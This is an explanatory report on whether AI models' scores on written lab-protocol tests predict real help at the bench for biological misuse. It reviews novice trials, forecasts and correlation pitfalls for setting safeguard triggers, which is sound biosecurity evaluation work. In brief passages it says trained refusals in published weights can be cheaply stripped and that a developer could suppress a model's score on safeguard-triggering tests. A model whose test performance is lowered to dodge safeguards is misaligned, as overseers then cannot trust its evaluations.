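# When written laboratory-protocol scores justify safeguards against biological misuse of AI

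## What paper protocol scores measure and what they are asked to predict

A paper protocol score is an AI model's result on a written laboratory task that is graded without anyone doing the experiment. Companies that build large language models use these scores to help decide whether a model could give dangerous assistance to someone who wants to misuse biology, and therefore needs safeguards. The companies would rather know the bench outcome, which is whether a person or robot following the model's advice gets the experiment to work in a physical laboratory. But a bench trial requires a laboratory, participants and a lot of time, while a written test requires only a model and a marking scheme.

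A protocol is a set of written instructions for an experiment. It lists the materials and quantities, gives the steps in order with their times and temperatures, and often describes what the worker should see if the experiment is working. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes protocols as generally hard for non-experts to write or follow. According to the institute, an expert takes several hours to write one, while an AI model takes seconds.

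### Four kinds of written test

In the simplest kind of test, the writer plants an error in a working protocol and the model has to find it. For example, a protocol for extracting DNA from strawberries might say to mash the fruit with detergent and salt, strain the pulp, and pour cold water on top. The model is told that no white strands appeared. The right answer is that the last liquid should have been cold alcohol, which makes the DNA clump together. BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) works this way, and so does ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench suite of biology tests. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe a harder successor, ProtocolQA2. They told biologists to insert an error that would make the experiment fail unambiguously, and then to ask which error could explain the failure. The model may name only one, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once.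 The original ProtocolQA was multiple-choice, and on several parts of LAB-Bench models came close to a perfect score or passed human experts. Testers call this saturation, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. On LABBench2, accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task.

Troubleshooting questions start from a symptom, and the written protocol may be sound. For example, a photograph might show food colouring leaving a gel at the wrong end because a teacher swapped the two leads that supply the electric current. The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that examines AI models for developers before release. The test has 322 questions, some with images, on practical work such as isolating viruses and growing tissue. SecureBio chose methods that are useful for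 both medicine and misuse, and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

Working scientists more often need to change a protocol than to repair one. For example, a published method measures how fast baker's yeast makes gas by watching a balloon swell on the neck of a flask, and a scientist wants to run it in a plastic plate with 96 tiny wells. A good answer requires scaling down the quantities and recognizing that the gas must be measured another way because the balloon no longer fits. To test this kind of task, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work, and turned the differences into 149 questions with marking schemes. Each point in a scheme is weighted by importance and earns no, partial or full credit.

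Last, a tester can ask for a whole protocol from scratch: "Write a method by which a school class could test whether cinnamon slows the growth of bread mould." Graders then check the answer against a rubric, a list of what a sound answer must contain. Here the rubric might include untreated slices for comparison, equal moisture, sealed bags and a rule for measuring the mould. The UK AI Security Institute grades protocols for much harder tasks on a ten-point feasibility scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component.

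### How models compare with experts in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute first saw a model outperform experts at written troubleshooting in mid-2024. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight tests and found that OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, scored twice as high as experts on the text-only part of VCT. By the end of 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on the institute's own troubleshooting questions. Experts scored 44% in biology, which implies a score of a little over 80% for the models.

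These results are already out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on VCT and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The PhD-level specialists scored low mostly because the questions are hard, and a model that scores nearly three times as high does not necessarily have three times their skill in a laboratory. Progress has also become uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on VCT than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but lower on SecureBio's tests of everyday molecular biology and of very rare specialist knowledge.

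Models do less well at adapting protocols. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit on BenchBench-Protocol, and the eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Claude Opus 5 still missed about a quarter of the credit when only the best of its ten attempts at each question counted. Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks and had no experts take the test, so nobody can tell whether a good scientist would score higher or lower than 59.2%.

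The gap is wider still when a model has to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, gave AI agents a laboratory's real records up to a decision point and asked for the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted the earlier experiments well but seldom made the same choice as the laboratory, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. With 20 tasks and one run at each, the margin of error is large (34% to 48% for GPT-6 Astra). Still, the result fits the pattern of failures that Sivakumar and colleagues noticed, in which models did comparatively well at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion and worse where an expert would simply know which approach was most likely to work.

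OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, also warns that tests using charts and pictures from published papers can miss the failed runs, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that real laboratory work produces. OpenAI therefore built BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data.

Different companies' figures may also not be directly comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, at least in part, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Developers also reported results from different versions of VCT under the same name. SecureBio tests every model with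 the same procedure, so comparisons among its own figures are more reliable.

### The chain from score to harm

A developer that treats a high score as a warning makes three inferences: from the score to what the model can do, from the model's ability to what a user achieves at the bench, and from success at the bench to the capacity to cause harm.

A score can understate or overstate a model's ability. A capable model can score low if testers put little effort into elicitation, the prompting, tools and training used to get its best performance. Scores also depend on how testers count refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its headline scores, while Sivakumar and colleagues gave a refusal zero, so a model that refuses often could score high under the first rule and very low under the second. Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's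 test on especially worrying human pathogens, so its score there reflects only the few it answered. A model may also gain marks by spotting patterns in how people write test questions. SecureBio made a second version of VCT that is more resistant to such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which is decent evidence that shortcuts do not explain its result.

Even with an able model, a user needs some skill, the right materials and equipment, and enough time to get an experiment to work. The person who writes a test question also does part of the user's work in advance. Whoever wrote the item about the food colouring had already noticed what was odd, photographed it and left out everything irrelevant. A beginner may not notice the problem, may photograph the wrong thing, or may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. On the other hand, a real user can go back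 and forth with the model many times. Sivakumar and colleagues allowed only a single answer, and they think models might do better if they could ask questions.

Much of the argument about this step concerns tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to convey in writing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026, for SecureBio) uses an existing division of it into three types. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually has not. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. A written test can measure the weak type but not muscle memory, however many questions about technique it includes.

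Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long they take to acquire. They estimate days for manual techniques with a supervisor and weeks without one; weeks to months for running a whole protocol in order or recognising common failures; months to years for optimising a protocol; and years for diagnosing a failure that no manual covers. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but they disagree with people who group it with basic skills such as pipetting and conclude that inexperience will keep the public safe. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

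As evidence that the basics are within reach, they point to the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. But most of those students had teachers and an equipped laboratory, so the numbers show that many people can learn but are weak evidence about one person alone with a chatbot. VCT, a written test, concentrates on troubleshooting, which is near the slow end of the ranking. Novices are weakest there, and the models now beat the experts. If a model can supply the judgment that someone with a few weeks of hands-on practice lacks, then high scores are alarming. Only bench trials can settle whether judgment transfers that easily.

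Causing harm requires intent as well as laboratory skill, and nearly everyone who asks a model about cell culture has a legitimate reason. Someone who does mean harm would still have to obtain dangerous material, work with it undetected and turn a successful experiment into a weapon. Test-makers deliberately widen the gap between test results and harm, for good reason, by using harmless organisms and leaving out the most hazardous methods. Success with a harmless organism is therefore evidence about related skills, and a separate argument is needed to show that those skills carry over to dangerous ones.

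### Uplift, safeguards and two kinds of mistake

Uplift is how much better people do with the AI model than with the internet alone. A model can give excellent advice and still provide almost no uplift if any search engine would have turned up the same advice. A high paper protocol score does not include this comparison.

Researchers can also measure uplift itself on paper. The UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this is a smaller effect than "4.7 times as likely". If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a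 success rate of about 54%, which is still a large difference. This kind of study tests the user as well as the model, but still without materials, equipment or a bench.

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse: training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A trigger is a rule stating which test result puts which safeguards in force. A missed danger, or false negative, occurs when a model gives dangerous help but its test result doesn't trigger safeguards. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the rule puts safeguards on a model that gives no dangerous help, and a student with an innocent question about viruses may get no answer. Lowering the score that triggers safeguards reduces missed dangers but adds false alarms, unless the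 test also improves.

### Three separate questions

Disputes over these scores often conflate three questions that need different kinds of evidence. One is the statistical question of how scores relate to outcomes at the bench. The two may be correlated, so that models with higher scores also tend to help users more. Correlation is enough to rank models, but not to determine how much help a given model provides. Calibration is a stricter requirement. If a score implies that three in ten users will succeed, about three in ten should succeed when tested. Or the score might be an upper bound that real performance at the bench should not exceed, in which case a low score would be reassuring even if a high one proved little.

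How sure a developer must be before it acts depends on how much harm a missed danger would do compared with a false alarm, which a correlation coefficient does not measure. Developers sometimes have a test before they have decided what result would justify acting. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift.

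The same score might justify a temporary filter but leave open whether publishing the model's weights is safe. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter and loosen it later if the concern proves unfounded. Once the developer publishes the weights, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and turn off any monitoring, and the developer can no longer fix weaknesses that come to light.

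## Bench trials of novices helped by AI

A bench trial tests whether a model's advice leads to a working experiment. Researchers give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, put both groups in a laboratory, and count who succeeds. Few such trials exist. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest public one. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the study. By comparison, METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million.

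### A randomised trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. After everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

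The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 at the start, and GPT-5 in the later weeks. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and a written test of DNA cloning, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. The trial is therefore close to a direct test of whether models with high scores on written protocol tests help beginners do lab work.

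Participants received a goal but no protocol or teacher. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks were handling tiny volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence", which models the path from a genetic sequence to a virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

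Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as the trial's main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

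The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, most clearly at cell culture, though its advantage there just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and significant (P = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because people may drop out when they are making no progress, and excluding them can undo some of the balance created by random assignment. The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. Still, the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so a real benefit on this task seems likely.

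In the internet group, 55% of the novices learned cell culture with no mentor and no AI. Students usually learn it from a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The result supports the view of Jia and colleagues that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills, at least when someone else supplies the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues also counted how many people completed each smaller step within the tasks. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps they tracked (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17), all but the last step of cloning. This count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead shows up again at every later step. A statistical model that allows for this order gave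 a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Most likely, AI helped novices get started and make progress but had much less effect on whether they finished.

### Why the result does not mean zero uplift

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the result.

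The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. A trial of about 150 people would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference (its statistical power). But only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, to a completion rate of about 17%, about a quarter of the time.

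Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates a difficulty for each task and a skill level for each participant, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a new task of the same general kind, the model predicted that people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. The estimate for the core sequence was lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

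The pooled estimate of 1.42 is the most informative number from the trial, but Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished. Five tasks also give little basis for predicting results on a sixth, although other versions of the statistical model gave similar estimates. If the analysis is sound, mid-2025 AI models probably gave novices a modest benefit, and an average benefit above about 2.6 times is unlikely.

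Hong and colleagues warn, however, against treating their result, which is an average over novices, as an estimate of the worst case. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong, and some people barely used the models. METR notes that trials of this kind measure the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. A determined person who is good at getting help from AI might gain far more than the average student, and might also keep going for longer than eight weeks.

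The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a novice acting alone. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore could not have shown whether AI is especially helpful in setting up a laboratory or finding supplies. If most people fail at those steps no matter what help they have, even a large benefit at the bench would matter less.

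### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected advance forecasts from 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence.

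| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, so the comparison between groups is noisy.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish. They predicted 27%, but only four of 77 succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. They also predicted that AI would multiply the completion rate by about 2.25 (27 divided by 12), and that ratio lies inside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the work was too hard for most novices with mid-2025 AI, but only weak evidence that AI made little relative difference.

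Parry and colleagues then asked how the result changed people's view of the danger. Before the results were known, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold effect at the bench thus roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. These are opinions about a rare event, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest that informed people see bench work as only one of several obstacles to causing harm.

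### The same generation of models on written tasks

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices with much the same models, but only on tasks done on a computer. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, ran it with SecureBio and two universities. The 57 novices attempted questions from eight sets of biological tasks, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people without a scientific background worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and some programming experience, typically did one long task each, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

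Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts using the internet on four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices could use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants also had. So these models helped novices a lot on written tests, but gave them at best modest help at the bench.

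Differences other than the laboratory setting may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. They had different participants, and some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience in testing language models. Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, and some people found test questions posted online, although Zhang and colleagues took steps to limit the effect. A more basic difference is that participants could earn credit for each written question separately, while a participant in the bench trial had to get every step of three tasks right to count as a success.

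They also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using models, because the novices asked poor questions or didn't use the best help on offer. Some of the models' ability was therefore lost before any lab work began. A model's own score on a written protocol overstates what a novice can do with the same model, even on paper.

The numbers from these studies are also on different scales, and it is easy to misread them when they stand side by side.

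| Study | What counted as success | Type of ratio | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Finishing three core tasks at the bench | Completion rates | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical single task at the bench, pooled | Completion rates | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers to written tasks | Accuracy | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
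| UK AI Security Institute | Writing a feasible protocol | Odds | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |

A ratio of completion rates divides one percentage by another. An odds ratio makes the same effect look bigger, especially when success is common. In the cell culture task, the ratio of completion rates was 1.25, but the odds ratio for the same people was about 1.8. Either ratio also means little without the completion rate without AI. If AI multiplied the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by 4.16, about 27% would finish. If it multiplied the odds by 4.16, about 23% would. For cell culture, where 55% succeeded without AI, a completion ratio of 4.16 is impossible because more than 100% of people would have to succeed, while an odds ratio of 4.16 would give about 84%.

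An accuracy ratio can also be large when people are still mostly wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study by Zhang and colleagues, puts average accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, which means novices with AI still got about five in six questions wrong. The headline figure of 4.16 does not seem to be a simple ratio of those two averages, which would be about 3.4.

For these reasons, the comparison between 4.16 and 1.42 supports only the conclusion that AI may help novices substantially more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, draws the same conclusion. The two figures don't show that about a third of the benefit on paper carries over to the laboratory.

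### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, published evidence that the benefit shrank only partly because novices lacked the manual skill to follow good advice from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of Active Site's AI group, looking closely at the cloning task.

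In the first part of that task, which needs no laboratory, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so it looked as though most had made the right choices and then failed at the lab work.

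The notebooks tell a different story. Many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, with the correct ones somewhere among them, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore classified people by what they actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the cloning task, AI group | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
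| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 began their last attempt with a design that could not have worked, however well they carried it out, and 17 had a workable design. Among people with a workable design, 12 out of 29 (41%) succeeded. Based on the original records, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56 (21%).

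The 41% is probably too high. People who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful or more able at the bench, and some of those with a bad design would no doubt have failed with a good one. The figures for the AI group also don't show whether its members chose worse than people using a search engine. They do show that lack of hand skill cannot account for most of the failures in this task. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice, which explains much of the rest. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

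The models made mistakes in reading DNA sequences and choosing parts, which a written test can cover. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models could find the sequences for such a design in online databases but struggled to assemble a complete one, for example because they put sequences in the wrong order. The models scored high on VCT and ProtocolQA but failed at a different written skill that the bench task required. Part of the gap between paper and bench results is therefore a gap between one written test and another, which developers could narrow without building a laboratory.

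Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much less well than 2026 models did. A written test would seldom reveal this weakness if experts wrote the questions, but it could if it used questions that real beginners had asked.

### Two smaller sources of bench evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over about three days, each had to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in the Active Site trial. The other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

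With so few people, a gap at least that large in favour of AI would appear about one time in four even if AI had no effect. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The published total for the internet group is three of five, but according to the accompanying description one more person succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, so the success rates do not measure what people could do alone.

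The pilot is more useful for its lessons about design. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that a task can reveal uplift only if few people manage it without AI, and they judged theirs too easy. Active Site's core sequence, by contrast, was so hard that almost nobody finished it, with or without AI. The cell culture task, where about half the internet group succeeded, gave a much clearer signal. The Los Alamos team suggests dividing an experiment into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, which would show where AI helps and lose less information.

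The advice also sometimes didn't fit the real equipment. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use audio and video often gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but users then complained that its long answers slowed their work.

The UK AI Security Institute is more optimistic, reporting that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The institute published no figures for this finding and described no comparison group, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was or how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

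Active Site's data do not show the same pattern. Hong and colleagues checked whether people who used the models more heavily did better at cell culture. Their best estimate suggested a benefit (an odds ratio of 1.39), but the interval, 0.71 to 2.73, is consistent with no effect or quite a strong one. Uploading more images made no visible difference. The two findings may not conflict, because Active Site's estimate is too imprecise to rule out the relationship that the institute describes.

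Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, because the amount of model use was not randomly assigned. Keen participants may ask more questions and also work more carefully, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Struggling participants may also ask more questions, which would make AI look less helpful than it is. A trial could settle this by training one randomly chosen group to use the models well and comparing it with a group that gets the same models without the training.

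Participants' opinions suggest that access to AI alone was not enough. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lowered their rating of how much it had helped them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Watching someone handle cells may teach sterile technique better than any written explanation, even one from a model that scores higher on written tests.

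### What newer models might change

Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, and the field has advanced considerably since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the trial's transcripts. A 2026 model recommended the correct pieces of DNA and the correct method where a mid-2025 model had got both wrong. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

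With better advice, the AI group might have had a success rate of about 32% on the cloning task, compared with 18% for the internet group. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed a workable design, and that 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, making about 25 successes among the 77 people in the AI group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the 41% comes from people who managed to find a workable design with weaker models. The core sequence would also still be difficult, since only 18% of the AI group produced the virus.

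The forecasters expected much slower progress. After seeing the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would finish the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They didn't have the later evidence that so many people had failed the cloning task because of wrong designs, which newer models can correct. That evidence is a good reason to think the forecasts are too low, although nobody has yet shown that the newer models' better advice improves results at the bench.

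METR has called for trials about twice a year, but published bench evidence lags behind the models. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the Active Site trial for evidence on novices doing laboratory tasks, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future studies. Experts in trials have mostly written protocols rather than carried them out. The figure of 1.42 therefore describes students using the models of mid-2025, and a developer deciding about a model in December 2026 has a much higher written score but no bench result of similar size to compare it with.

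## Correlation between written scores and bench results

If models with higher written scores reliably gave users more help at the bench, a developer could use a new model's score in place of a trial not yet run. Researchers usually measure such a relationship with the correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when all the points on a graph lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no straight-line trend, and −1 when the points all lie on a falling line. But each point can stand for a protocol, a user or a model, and a strong correlation across one of these does not imply a correlation across the others.

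### Protocols, users and models

Researchers could look for a correlation by grading 100 AI-written protocols on paper and trying them all in a laboratory. A high correlation would mean the graders can tell a working protocol from a faulty one, which would help a scientist choose which protocol to try first. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), a summary of a talk by Bryce Cai of SecureBio, reports that his team validated AI-written protocols in laboratories. This is good evidence that models can write working protocols. But to estimate a correlation, a team would also have to try protocols that graders had marked down, and few laboratories want to spend money on those.

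A correlation across users shows whether people who do better on paper, or who have some other trait, also do better at the bench. It may have nothing to do with AI. In the Active Site trial, people in the internet group with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). The odds ratio in the AI group was nearly the same, at 1.84, although its interval of 0.94 to 3.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Reasoning ability therefore helped to predict who would succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that it affected how much AI helped.

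In a correlation across models, each point is one model, with its written score on one axis and its users' success rate at the bench on the other. A trigger for new models requires this kind of correlation because the developer wants to use a new model's written score to predict what its users will achieve at the bench. The Active Site trial cannot provide it because participants could switch freely between models, so the trial produced one bench result for a whole collection of models. The Los Alamos pilot cannot serve as a second point because it used a different task, and two points would be too few to establish a correlation anyway.

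Written scores can correlate positively with bench results across one model's protocols but negatively across models. Suppose that, among the protocols any one model writes, the more detailed ones earn higher marks and work more often. A newer model writes much more detail and earns a higher average mark, but beginners lose their place in its long answers and finish fewer experiments. This is a realistic worry because the novices at Los Alamos complained that long answers slowed them down.

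### Five models with two possible outcomes

Even a correlation across models can be a poor guide to danger. Imagine five models with written scores from 30 to 90, and two possible sets of bench results:

| Written score | Bench success: gradual rise | Bench success: sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 5% |
| 45 | 6% | 5% |
| 60 | 7% | 5% |
| 75 | 8% | 5% |
| 90 | 9% | 60% |
| Correlation | 1.0 | 0.71 |

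With the gradual rise, the correlation is perfect, but replacing the worst model with the best adds only four successes per 100 users. With the sudden jump, the correlation is lower because the points don't lie close to a straight line, yet the best model raises the success rate from 5% to 60%. A developer that required a correlation of at least 0.8 before acting would act in the first case but not in the second.

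The best-fitting straight line through the sudden jump predicts 38% success for the top model, far below the true 60%, and an impossible −6% for the weakest. A developer that had tested only the first four models would have seen no relationship, and might have dismissed written scores just before they began to matter a great deal. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns of jumps like this. It gives the example of coding agents, which spread very quickly once they were good enough for real software work, and says that it may be impossible to know in advance where such thresholds lie in biology.

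The correlation coefficient also doesn't measure the slope of the line, which is the gain in bench success for each extra mark (one percentage point per 15 marks in the gradual rise). Success rates of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45% would also give a correlation of 1.0. The coefficient doesn't depend on how many people succeed without AI, either. If 9% of people with only the internet succeed, even the best model in the gradual-rise column provides no uplift, and the correlation is still 1.0. A developer therefore needs both the slope and a comparison with an internet-only group.

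### Why correlations across models mislead

Written scores have risen with nearly every generation of models, and bench success may well rise too. Any two quantities that increase over time will be correlated, even if they are otherwise unrelated. If the five imaginary models had been released six months apart, their release dates would predict bench success exactly as well as their written scores. It would be much better evidence that the test itself is useful if higher-scoring models did better at the bench than lower-scoring models released at about the same time.

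General ability causes a similar problem. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the nine models they tested differed in overall performance but had similar strengths and weaknesses across areas of laboratory work. If one broad ability drives most scores, a test of protocols may predict bench success no better than a test of mathematics. Such a prediction might be good enough while all of a model's abilities improve together, but it would fail for a model whose developer had removed biology from the training data or trained it intensively on laboratory work. SecureBio also points out that a company could suppress its model's performance on a test that triggers safeguards while the underlying ability continued to grow.

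Saturation can hide a real relationship between written scores and bench results. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across a wide range of models, but recent models' written scores are only a quarter as spread out. Among recent models alone, the correlation falls to about 0.32, even though each extra mark still goes with the same average improvement at the bench. A ceiling on the test hides even more, because two models that both score 95% may differ greatly on harder questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described tests in developers' reports had all saturated rapidly, including tests of practical laboratory skill.

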